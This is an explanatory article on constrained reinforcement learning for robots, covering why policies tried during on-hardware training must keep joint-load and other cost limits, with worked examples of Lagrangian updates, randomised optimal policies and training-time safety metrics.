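# Keeping Constraints Satisfied While a Robot Learns: Why It Is Harder than Maximising Return, and What Sample Budgets Change

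## Rewards, costs and thresholds in robot learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions with good results more likely. In robotics, the program controls a physical machine, and the trials are real movements that can go badly. A robot still learning to walk falls over, and an arm still learning to handle a cup may crush it.

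Safe reinforcement learning adds limits to this process. Besides a reward to maximise, the designer supplies a second signal that counts unsafe events and a number that the count should not exceed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximising reward while satisfying the safety constraints "during training and deployment". Satisfying them during training is harder, because a robot that learns on its own hardware has to start moving before it has learned how.

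For a long time most researchers avoided the difficulty by training in simulation, where falls do no damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that the real world would prove too hard to simulate well and that training would therefore move onto real machines. They thought the field should adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard way of stating the safety problem. Researchers still usually train legged robots in simulation, but in *Gait in Eight* (2025), Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk with eight minutes of training on the robot itself.

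### The learning loop

A four-legged robot learning to trot might be the size of the robot in *Gait in Eight*, which weighs 12 kg, is 60 cm long and has three motors in each leg. At every time step, the onboard computer reads the joint angles, the joint speeds, and the tilt and motion of the trunk from the sensors. The policy, a neural network, turns these observations into twelve numbers, one for each joint. Each number is an offset from the joint's angle when the robot stands still. A filter smooths the offsets, and a conventional controller drives the motors towards the resulting angles. The robot moves, and the next step begins with new sensor readings.

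Each step also produces a reward. In Bohlinger and colleagues' design, the reward is highest when the trunk moves at the desired speed, and it falls when the body tilts or turns off course, or when the motors use a lot of torque (turning force).

The trotting robot also has a cost, which is 1 for every time step in which the load on a joint exceeds a set limit and 0 for every other step. The motors of the robot in *Gait in Eight* deliver 9 newton-metres nominally and 18 at peak. A designer might set the limit between these figures, because loads in that range heat the motors and wear the gears without breaking anything immediately. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which someone puts the robot back at the start. The designer accepts an average of 25 overloaded steps per episode. Similar costs are common in the literature. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic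 Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives simulated walking robots a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit and allows 5 such steps in 1,000. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) uses a cost that applies when a legged robot's body leans more than 15 degrees.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, separate execution from training. During execution, new observations change the robot's next action but not the network's parameters. Training then uses the records of execution to change those parameters. The robot therefore runs a fixed policy for N episodes, called rollouts. The algorithm updates the policy from the recorded data, the new policy goes onto the robot, and the cycle repeats K times. Some algorithms update the network after every step, which blurs the boundary between the two phases but changes nothing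 in principle. Every policy before the last is an intermediate policy. Intermediate policies are not meant for the finished product, but they drive the same motors and load the same joints as the final one.

The number of cycles is limited. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or to reset the scene. Each time a walking robot falls, somebody has to pick it up and perhaps repair it. A project's sample budget is the number of steps, episodes or hours available to it.

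### The constrained problem

Write π for a policy, r_t and c_t for the reward and the cost at step t, and H for the number of steps in an episode. Two quantities then describe how good and how safe the policy is:

J_R(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H]

J_C(π) = E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_H]

J_R is the return and J_C the expected cost. The symbol E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. These differ even when the policy stays the same, because the floor and the starting pose vary, the sensors are noisy, and the policy itself usually picks its actions with some randomness. With d for the threshold, the task is to

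maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the trotting robot, d is 25. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the distribution of starting states, and r, c, H and d. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

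The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and the worked case in the table of contents is a queue rather than a robot. Altman could assume known transition probabilities and a small number of states, which make the problem a linear program that a computer can solve exactly. A robot's designer cannot assume these, because a robot has continuous states and unknown friction. Its learner must find out from experience both how to earn reward and what its actions cost.

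Many papers weight later steps less, multiplying the reward and cost of step t by γ^t for some discount factor γ just below 1. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the undiscounted sum over a fixed episode, which has the advantage that a designer can count it. The two scales are easy to confuse. With γ = 0.99, a robot that overloads a joint one step in forty has a discounted cost of about 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5, so a threshold of 25 on that scale would allow an overload every fourth step.

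The best policy in a CMDP may need randomness, which the best policy in an unconstrained problem never does. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25 and the robot has only two gaits. The gentle gait earns a return of 400 at an expected cost of 10, and the fast one earns 700 at a cost of 40. A policy that always uses the same gait must use the gentle one, because the fast one exceeds the limit. But a policy that tosses a coin before each episode to choose the gait has an expected return of 550 and an expected cost of 25, which exactly meets the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives the same result from a smaller example, in which banning randomness can reduce the return by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

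The example also shows why subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward cannot replace the threshold. If the penalty is w units of reward for each overloaded step, the fast gait scores higher when w is below 10, and the expected cost is 40. When w is above 10, the gentle gait scores higher, and the robot uses less than half of the cost the designer allows. At exactly 10, both gaits and every mixture of them score 300, so the penalised reward does not favour the mixture with a cost of 25 over the fast gait with a cost of 40. The torque penalty in *Gait in Eight*, 0.0003 times the squared torque, also has a fixed weight. It discourages heavy loads, but a designer cannot tell from the weight how many the trained robot will produce.

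### Critics and temporal-difference learning

Judging a policy by running whole episodes and adding up the cost is slow, and the total does not show which of a thousand actions led to the cost. Most methods therefore train critics, which are functions (again usually neural networks) that predict future reward or cost. The cost critic takes the robot's present state and a possible action, and predicts how many overloaded steps will follow before the episode ends if the policy carries on from there. The policy update then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost.

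One way to train such a predictor is to wait until the episode is over, count, and correct each prediction towards the count. Temporal-difference learning uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, without waiting for the episode to end. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates this in its chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* with a drive home from the office. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to need 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The trip from the highway exit takes 23 minutes in total. A learner that waits for the outcome finds, once the driver is home, that the prediction at the exit was 8 minutes too low. A temporal-difference learner can correct that prediction while the driver is still behind the truck. The 10 minutes that have passed and the 10 still expected make 20,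 so the earlier prediction of 15 looks 5 minutes too low.

For the cost critic the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (cost of this step + estimate at the next step − old estimate)

where α is a small step size and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the critic's estimate is 12 further overloaded steps. The robot lands hard on one leg, which costs 1, and in the new state the estimate is 14. The bracket comes to 1 + 14 − 12 = 3, and with α = 0.1 the old estimate rises from 12 to 12.3. With a neural network the algorithm does not overwrite a single number but adjusts the network's weights so as to shrink the square of this error.

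The 14 in that calculation is another output of the same critic, not a measurement, so the critic learns partly from its own predictions. This is called bootstrapping. It makes learning fast because every step yields a correction, and information about a hard landing spreads back to the states that lead up to it. Errors spread back the same way, and in cost critics they tend to be dangerous because they make the estimated cost too low.

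### On-policy and off-policy data

Learning methods also differ in which data they may use. An on-policy method updates the policy only from rollouts of that same policy, so after each update it discards the old rollouts and collects new ones. An off-policy method stores every step in a replay buffer, as a record of observation, action, reward, cost and next observation, and uses these records repeatedly.

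Old records stay useful when the policy changes because they show how the motors and the floor respond to a command, whichever policy gave it. If the robot overloaded a joint by pushing off with a hind leg in a certain pose, that record still holds under the new policy. Only what happens after the recorded step depends on the policy. The algorithm therefore takes the recorded cost and next observation, finds the action the current policy would choose there, and uses the critic's estimate for that action in the temporal-difference rule. One second of robot data can be used in many updates this way, so the robot needs fewer steps to reach the same skill.

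Bohlinger and colleagues contrast their eight minutes of training with the usual on-policy training of legged robots, which relies on thousands of simulated copies running in parallel. Earlier work on real quadrupeds made 20 updates for each step the robot took, while CrossQ, the off-policy algorithm in *Gait in Eight*, makes one. In the paper's simulations, CrossQ learned a good forward gait after about one minute of training, and the earlier method needed nearly five times as long.

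Reusing old data makes a cost threshold harder to enforce. Fresh rollouts give a direct measurement of J_C for the policy now on the robot. A replay buffer mixes costs from many past policies, so the algorithm has to infer the current policy's cost from a critic. Off-policy methods also often explore with a different policy from the one they are training, and nothing in the basic method holds the exploring policy to the threshold. Li and colleagues give this as a reason why most safe methods are still on-policy, and claim that on-policy methods satisfy the limit "naturally" during data collection. That seems too generous, because a direct measurement of the cost is useful but may well show that the policy exceeds the threshold.

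### The primal-dual method

Most algorithms for CMDPs build on one simple scheme. It replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable one, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm changes the policy so as to increase

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

While λ stays put this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r, because the term λd is the same for every policy. In the second step the algorithm changes the multiplier:

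λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated J_C − d)).

The number η is a step size. If the estimated cost is above the threshold, λ rises and overloaded steps are penalised more heavily in the next policy update. If it is below, λ falls. The max stops λ from turning negative, which would reward the robot for overloading its joints. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. The scheme is called "primal-dual" because, in the terms of optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. *CSPO* (2026) calls it the canonical first-order approach to CMDPs and cites PPO-Lag as an example. PPO-Lag adds a multiplier to PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, and dates back to the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues.

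Return to the robot with a fast gait (return 700, cost 40) and a gentle one (return 400, cost 10), and let λ = 9 and η = 0.1. At this price the fast gait scores 700 − 9 × 15 = 565 and the gentle one 400 + 9 × 15 = 535, so the policy trots fast. Five rollouts cost 52, 31, 44, 38 and 35, an average of 40. The multiplier becomes

max(0, 9 + 0.1 × (40 − 25)) = 10.5.

Now the fast gait scores 542.5 and the gentle one 557.5, and the next policy update favours the gentle gait. A single update moves a neural network only part of the way, so the robot ends up with something in between. The next five rollouts cost 17, 30, 19, 26 and 18, an average of 22, and the multiplier becomes

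max(0, 10.5 + 0.1 × (22 − 25)) = 10.2.

The penalty for overload rose only after the robot had run five episodes at an average of 40. The rule corrects a violation only after it has happened on the hardware. Because λ accumulates past errors, it can also overshoot and oscillate. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to reduce this problem.

Whether the second batch was safe depends on the kind of constraint the designer meant. A constraint on expected cost requires J_C to be at most 25, and an average of 22 suggests that the policy meets it, even though two of the five episodes went over. A constraint on the probability of a violation limits how often a single episode may exceed 25, for instance to one episode in twenty. A constraint on every state allows no violation at any step, so a low average does not show that the policy meets it. Kushwaha and colleagues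 put torque limits in this last group because exceeding one even once can ruin the actuator. The same joint can have both an average and an absolute limit. A designer can sensibly allow 25 steps of moderate overload per episode for wear, but none at the torque that strips a gear. Learning alone has trouble with absolute limits, so engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that checks each action before it reaches the motors.

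## Why the policies tried during training must be safe as well as the final one

Suppose the trotting robot's policy goes through 50 updates, and the robot runs five episodes before each one. By the end it has moved for 250 episodes, or 250,000 time steps, under policies that nobody intends to keep. A guarantee that the finished policy overloads the joints at most 25 times per episode covers none of this movement. The case for wanting more than that guarantee rests on four claims:

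1. A robot that learns on its own hardware needs data from that hardware.
2. The data come from running intermediate policies.
3. A violation does real damage, whichever policy causes it.
4. A safe final policy does not undo the damage.

If all four are true, a guarantee about the final policy alone is not enough. Write π_0 for the policy at the start and π_K for the policy after the last update. A guarantee about the result of training has the form J_C(π_K) ≤ d. Safety during training requires

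J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 0 to K.

This includes π_0, which is awkward, because no data from the robot exist when π_0 first runs.

Almost by definition, a robot learning on hardware gets its data by running intermediate policies on that hardware. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out that a real system has no separate training environment, so all the data come from the system itself and exploratory actions have the same consequences as any others. Their only statement about damage is the general one that almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves and their surroundings.

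Damage done during training is often permanent. An engineer can reload an earlier policy in seconds, but Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?*, their survey of robots that improve themselves from experience, that this does not reverse a mechanical fault. They add that wear can invalidate later safety assessments. If early policies grind down the gears, the robot running the final policy is no longer in the condition it was in when it produced the first data, which is another reason a guarantee about that policy may fail.

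Small risks also add up over training. Zhou and colleagues use the union bound, a rule that the probability of at least one of several events is never larger than the sum of their probabilities:

Pr(at least one violation in K rounds) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K.

Here δ_k is an upper limit on the probability of a violation in round k. If each of the 250 episodes counts as a round and has at most a one in a thousand chance of stripping a gear, the bound is 250 × 0.001, or 25%. If the chance is exactly one in a thousand and the episodes are independent, the actual probability is 1 − 0.999^250, about 22%. Most engineers would hesitate to accept that risk for the whole training run, though few would worry about the risk in a single episode.

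### Safe results and safe training

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues divided safe-learning methods by when they are safe. Some methods filter the policy's actions with a safety layer, and these had learned a task without any violations. Others break the constraints during training but produce a trained policy that respects them. They put Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in the second group. This 2017 method limits how far each update can move the policy and requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the threshold.

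CPO is designed to respect the limit at every update, and Zhou and colleagues credit it with doing so approximately. A policy that approximately meets a threshold of 25 may have an expected cost of 28, in which case it violates the constraint while it gathers data.

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) repeated the distinction a year later in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They also warned against leaving safety to a watchdog, a separate controller that takes over in an emergency, because a policy that does not account for the constraints may come to depend on the watchdog's interventions.

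In defining safe exploration, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*) write that its essential difference from safe reinforcement learning in general is that "all intermediate policies must also be safe". Their definition constrains every state rather than the expected cost, and the learner cannot avoid a violation by ending the episode just before it happens. The second condition suits a legged robot, since cutting the power in mid-stride does not prevent a fall.

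Yang and colleagues also explain that a learner with no knowledge of its environment cannot ensure that every policy it tries is safe, because it can discover that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Some prior knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as a rough model of the robot's legs with known limits on its error. A paper that claims safe intermediate policies should therefore state what its method assumes.

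### Training in simulation

The most common way to avoid needing every policy tried during training to be safe is to train in simulation, so that only the final policy runs on the robot. Yang and colleagues call this offline training and online implementation, and they accept that it removes the need for safe exploration. Researchers also used simulation to train the humanoid and drone policies with robust safe gradient flow, a rule for updating policies under constraints.

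With this arrangement, a guarantee about the final policy would be enough if it still held on the robot, but experiments show that it may not. *SPiDR* (2025) compares two ways of moving a policy from simulation to real hardware without further training. The usual one is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies properties such as friction from episode to episode so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. In two tasks on real systems, policies trained this way satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it dramatically in reality. One of the tasks used a remote-control car, which often overshot its target.

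The *SPiDR* method produced more cautious policies, which satisfied the constraint on the real systems. The car drove more slowly but also did better on the task, because it did not overshoot. This is good evidence that careful simulation can sometimes avoid unsafe trials altogether. It also shows that satisfying a constraint in an ordinary simulator is weak evidence that the real robot will satisfy it.

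In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) show how such a gap arises. They train a policy to steer a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, in a simplified model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On a real drone, a separate low-level controller needs time to bring it to the commanded angle. Until then, the thrust points in the wrong direction and the drone drifts from the path that was safe in the model.

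Their main theorem puts a number on the loss. If the policy stays in the safe region of the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, then it stays there in the full system with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e_0 + βD) / (1 − α).

In this formula, e_0 is the initial tracking error, the difference between actual and commanded tilt, and D limits the total change in the commands over the episode. For the low-level controller, α is the fraction of the error that remains after one step, and β is the new error added by each unit of change in the command. L measures how strongly a wrong tilt disturbs the drone's movement. With the made-up values δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, α = 0.8, e_0 = 0 and βD = 0.1, the last term is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05, and the guaranteed probability falls from 97.5% to 92.5%.

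The theorem also suggests requiring more safety in the simplified model than the robot needs. This remedy is limited because D grows with every change of command. A trotting robot changes its commands at each of 1,000 steps, so the subtracted term could easily exceed 1, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the theorem in simulation. The drone had to reach a goal on the edge of the safe region, and they ran it from 100 starting conditions for each setting of the low-level controller. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, so that the drone reached the commanded tilt late and overshot it. The policy was the same in every run, so its safety depended on the controller, which its training did not account for.

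### Recorded data and the return to hardware

Recorded data offer another way to avoid unsafe trials. A factory or laboratory often has logs from an older controller, and an algorithm can train a first policy from these without moving the robot. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe this situation as common, but note that the logs probably contain very few violations, which is a particular problem for constraints. If the older controller walked the robot gently for a year, the logs contain thousands of steps at low load and almost none at high load. A cost critic trained on them has little basis for predicting which new movements would cause overloads.

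Logged data can also improve a policy only so far. In the procedure that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe, the algorithm trains π_0 on the old controller's data, runs π_0 to collect new data, trains π_1 on that data, and so on. After the first round, the robot is therefore running intermediate policies again. An engineer can try to estimate from existing data whether each new policy will satisfy the constraints before running it, but this gets harder as the new policy differs more from those that produced the data.

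The same happens when a policy from simulation needs adjusting. According to Yang and colleagues, the robot meets conditions outside the region it knows to be safe whether it is fine-tuning on the real system or learning from scratch. A good starting policy does help, since the robot may already walk and may need only a few updates instead of hundreds. Researchers have tried this combination of recorded data and further practice on a race car. But every update still produces a policy that the robot has never run, and each one must satisfy J_C(π_k) ≤ d.

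Zhou and colleagues discuss Safe Continual Domain Adaptation (SCDA, 2025), an attempt to keep such updates safe. SCDA first trains a policy across varied simulated conditions, then lets it adapt on a robot while penalising changes to the network parameters that mattered most in simulation. In the robot experiments, the policy forgot less of what it had learned and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. However, preserving the policy's earlier behaviour may not be enough to protect the robot. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study of simulated tasks with changing conditions in which less forgetting did not reliably preserve safety.

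### When early violations are cheap

The claim that violations do real damage is the easiest of the four to dispute. The designer of the trotting robot already accepts 25 overloaded steps per episode, and some robots tolerate much worse. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), a soft robot learned to balance in a single episode, entirely on hardware. It learned almost as well when the researchers buckled or broke half of its actuators midway through training. Because the researchers caused this damage, the experiment shows that this kind of robot can keep learning when damaged, but it doesn't show that learning is harmless.

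Reports of robots that broke because of what they tried while learning would be stronger evidence than general warnings, but they are harder to find. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) concerns a six-legged robot that must learn to move again after losing a leg. It warns that a wrong decision may damage such a robot further, but this describes a risk rather than an actual accident. Its introduction also recalls the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, where people had to rescue many of the machines after hardware failures. Those failures show that robots are fragile, but they are little evidence of the risks of learning, and how much a violation matters has to be judged for each robot.

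Where violations do little harm, there may even be a reason to allow more of them early in training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* that enforcing a constraint at full strength from the start can trap a learner in a poor solution. In their example, a robot must cross a field of obstacles. If it strictly avoids them from the first trial, it may settle on a long detour. If it can ignore them for a while, it finds the direct route and then learns to follow it without collisions.

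Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, builds this idea into CPO. At each update CPO adds the estimated change in expected cost to the current cost and requires the sum to stay within d. ESB-CPO adds an extra term to the estimated change, which depends on

α(1 − β) / (1 − α) × predicted future cost.

These α and β are different from those in the quadrotor theorem. β equals 1 while the episode's cost so far is within the limit, which makes the term zero, and β falls towards 0 as the cost rises further above the limit. The factor α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training.

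Suppose the trotting robot has already overloaded its joints 30 times in an episode with a limit of 25. Leaving discounting aside, ESB-CPO sets β to about 0.80. A state with a predicted future cost of 10 then contributes about 18 to the extra term early in training, when α = 0.9, and about 0.2 late in training, when α = 0.1. If the new policy makes the actions that lead to such states less likely, the term counts as an additional reduction in cost, which loosens the constraint and leaves room for risk elsewhere. If the new policy makes those actions more likely, the term tightens the constraint. Xu and colleagues expect the term to loosen the constraint more often, because most updates reduce the cost, and in their experiments it mostly did.

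Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks. In one, a drone had to fly round a circle without leaving a safe region. At first its return and cost were both high, close to those of an algorithm with no constraint, and then the cost fell to the limit. The extra budget in the early updates was much larger than the cost limit. In the other tasks, a four-legged robot and a rolling ball had to reach goals among barriers, and a car had to push a box. ESB-CPO matched or beat the best competing method on return in all four tasks, and its final cost met the limit or came very close. Removing the extra term, which leaves plain CPO, lowered the return and slightly lowered the cost.

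These results support the claim that a loose constraint helps exploration, at least in simulation. A simulated drone needs no repair after leaving its safe region, so the results do not show that better exploration justifies such violations on a physical robot. Xu and colleagues name more practical robotic tasks as future work.

A designer who accepts the trade still needs a limit during training, but the limit can change as training proceeds. The threshold might be 100 for the first ten updates and 25 for the remaining forty. With five episodes per update, this allows an expected total of 50 × 100 + 200 × 25 = 10,000 overloaded steps, compared with 6,250 at a constant threshold of 25, and an engineer can consider whether the gears will survive the extra 3,750. ESB-CPO has no such ceiling. It sets its early budget from its own estimates, which are least reliable at the beginning. No schedule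 makes sense for a torque that strips a gear at once, because the first violation may end the experiment.

### Measuring safety during training

Research papers often report only the trained policy's return and cost. The simplest addition is a count of violations over all of training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose a separate count for each constraint, because a single total can hide a shift from mild violations to serious ones. In the simulated tasks they published in 2020, the four-legged robot has constraints on joint angles, joint speeds, the upright position of the body and the force on its feet. A learner that cut its joint-speed violations by a hundred but added ten hard landings would have a lower total, yet might be worse for the robot. Counts can also mislead when a filter corrects the policy's actions. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging proposed and executed actions separately,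 because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy.

The cost rate is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps, so it can be used to compare training runs of different lengths. Ray and colleagues used it in their 2019 benchmark. For the trotting robot, a threshold of 25 in 1,000 steps is a cost rate of 0.025.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports cost rates for several algorithms on the simulated Circle2D tasks. A point has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it, and each step that touches or enters the circle costs 1. Each episode has at most 50 steps and a cost limit of 5, and training lasts a million steps. SAC-Lag combines a popular off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises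 steeply near the limit, and WCSAC applies the limit to the average of the worst half of episodes instead of all of them. The numbers of unsafe steps in the table are calculated from the cost rates, and the last column gives a measure of long violations in the final third of training.

| Task | Algorithm | Final cost per episode | Cost rate | Unsafe steps in training | Longest violations (share of episode) |
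|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-0 | SAC-Lag | 0 | 0.11 | about 110,000 | 0.35 |
| Circle2D-0 | SAC-LB | 0 | 0.09 | about 90,000 | 0.40 |
| Circle2D-1 | SAC-LB | 0.50 | 0.11 | about 110,000 | 0.32 |
| Circle2D-1 | WCSAC | 0.33 | 0.07 | about 70,000 | 0.25 |
| Circle2D-3 | CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | about 110,000 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D-3 | WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | about 110,000 | 0.50 |

In Circle2D-0, both learners finish with a cost of zero, so their trained policies look equally safe, but one took about 20,000 more unsafe steps during training. In Circle2D-1, the final costs are almost the same and far below the limit, but the number of unsafe training steps differs by about 40,000. These figures are averages over three training runs, so the exact gaps could change with more runs. Even the best of these learners took tens of thousands of unsafe steps before it reached a safe policy.

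Training can have a low cost rate even if some intermediate policies exceeded the threshold. Suppose the trotting robot tries 50 policies for five episodes each. The first five policies have an average cost of 160 per episode, and the other 45 have an average cost of 10. The total is 25 × 160 + 225 × 10 = 6,250 overloaded steps in 250 episodes. The cost rate is exactly 0.025, which the threshold allows, although the first five policies exceeded the threshold more than sixfold. To check whether the constraint was satisfied during training, an experimenter has to compare each policy's estimated J_C with d and report how many policies were over and by how much.

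The cost rate also doesn't show whether violations are consecutive. A motor overloaded for twenty steps in a row has no time to cool, whereas it could cool if those steps were scattered over the episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a period of training, usually a third of the training run. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches.

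The last column of the table shows what EMCC adds. In Circle2D-3, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but late in training the longest violations lasted about 25 steps in a row with WCSAC, or half an episode, and about 10 with CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. That is fair for long violations, but CPO finished with a cost of 8.28, well over the limit of 5, while WCSAC finished at almost zero. EMCC should therefore be reported with the final cost, and it is the wrong measure when the limit is absolute.

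EMCC has a practical advantage for machines that can fall. In a simulated task with a one-legged hopping robot, a fall ends the episode. During the first third of training, an on-policy method with a Lagrange multiplier had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB and looked safer, but its episodes were much shorter. Its longest violations took up a larger share of the episode, 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. A trotting robot that falls after 20 steps can overload its joints at every step and still have a cost below 25.

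## Why meeting a threshold is a stricter demand than raising a return

Comparing two jobs for the trotting robot makes precise the claim that safety during training is harder than a high return. In the first, the learner only has to finish with a policy whose return is close to the highest possible. In the second, every policy from π_0 to π_K must satisfy J_C(π_k) ≤ d, and the last one must have a return close to the highest that the threshold permits.

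Maximising return is a special case of maximising return while keeping cost within a threshold d. An episode has 1,000 steps and its total cost can't exceed 1,000, so every policy meets the threshold when d = 1,000. A learner that can solve the constrained problem for any threshold can therefore also maximise return alone, but a learner that can maximise return alone may fail at the constrained problem. The constrained problem is harder in that sense, though adding a constraint makes some individual problems easier.

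### A ranking for return, a level for cost

Suppose the robot can choose among three gaits, using estimates of each gait's return and cost. The cost threshold is 25, and for now the robot must pick one gait and keep to it.

| Gait | True return | True cost | Return overestimated by 15 | Cost underestimated by 4 | Cost overestimated by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 28 | 115 | 24 | 32 |
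| Medium | 90 | 22 | 105 | 18 | 26 |
| Gentle | 60 | 10 | 75 | 6 | 14 |

With correct figures, the algorithm picks the medium gait, which has the higher return of the two that meet the threshold. Adding 15 to every return doesn't change the choice, because the gaits stay in the same order. Subtracting 4 from every cost also keeps them in order, but the fast gait's cost now appears to be 24, which meets the threshold. The algorithm picks it, and the robot overloads its joints 28 times per episode. Adding 4 to every cost instead rules out the medium gait as well, and the return drops from 90 to 60.

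Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that critics' reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. But cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed threshold.

The primal-dual method makes that comparison when it updates the multiplier λ. While λ stays fixed, a constant error in the cost critic cancels out of the policy update, just as a constant error in the return does. However, the same error changes the update to λ. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.1, a true cost of 28 should raise λ by 0.3, but an estimate of 24 lowers it by 0.1, so the algorithm reduces the penalty for overloads even though the robot is over its limit.

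Real errors are rarely the same for every gait, so rankings can go wrong too. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper about programs that decide how long to compute before acting, proves that if no estimate is off by more than ξ, the option that looks best is the best whenever it leads all the others by more than 2ξ. The fast gait leads by 10 in return, so errors below 5 cannot change its first-place ranking. Comparisons with a threshold also need a margin. The costs of the fast and medium gaits are each 3 away from the limit, so errors below 3 cannot change which gaits pass. With these figures, the threshold tolerates less error than the ranking, but not dramatically less.

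Maximising return and satisfying constraints differ more in the consequences of a mistake. When two actions have nearly the same return, a critic can easily rank them wrongly, but *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that choosing the worse one then loses little. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) adds that noise does most harm when it is about as large as the gap between actions. It also warns that errors in return estimates can spread between states and make a clearly bad action look best.

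A policy whose cost exceeds the threshold d even slightly violates the constraint. An error of at most ξ can admit such a policy, though its cost cannot exceed d + ξ. Some designers could accept that small excess. But a designer who could accept a cost of 28 should have set the threshold at 28 instead of 24, and the same error of 4 could then have let the cost reach 32.

If the designer knows ξ, the algorithm can solve the problem with a safety margin, accepting only gaits with an estimated cost of at most d − ξ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, recommends a factor of safety for this reason and applies the limit to a deliberately inflated cost. With ξ = 4, however, the limit becomes 21, which excludes the medium gait even if the estimates are perfect, so the robot is safe but its return is 60 when it could have been 90.

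### The best policy uses the whole allowance

The medium gait leaves 3 of the 25 permitted overloads unused. Choosing between the fast and medium gaits by coin toss uses the full allowance on average, with an expected return of 95 and an expected cost of exactly 25. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if every policy that maximises return without the constraint breaks the limit, then every optimal policy under the constraint has an expected cost equal to the limit (J_C = d).

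The proof is a general version of the coin toss. Suppose a policy π were the best under the constraint and cost less than d. Let π′ be a best policy without the constraint. It costs more than d, and its return must be higher than that of π, since otherwise π would be an unconstrained best policy that meets the limit. Now use π′ in a fraction w of the episodes and π in the rest. Any w above zero raises the expected return, and the expected cost stays within the limit as long as

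w ≤ (d − J_C(π)) / (J_C(π′) − J_C(π)).

The right-hand side is positive because π is below the limit d. Some mixture therefore beats π without exceeding it, so π was not the best policy. For the medium and fast gaits, the largest permitted w is (25 − 22) / (28 − 22), or one half.

The best policy can randomise within a single state instead of making one random choice for each whole episode. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), when the best policy is unique and the constraint binds, the policy is deterministic in every state but one. In that state it chooses randomly between two actions, with probabilities that bring the cost exactly up to the threshold.

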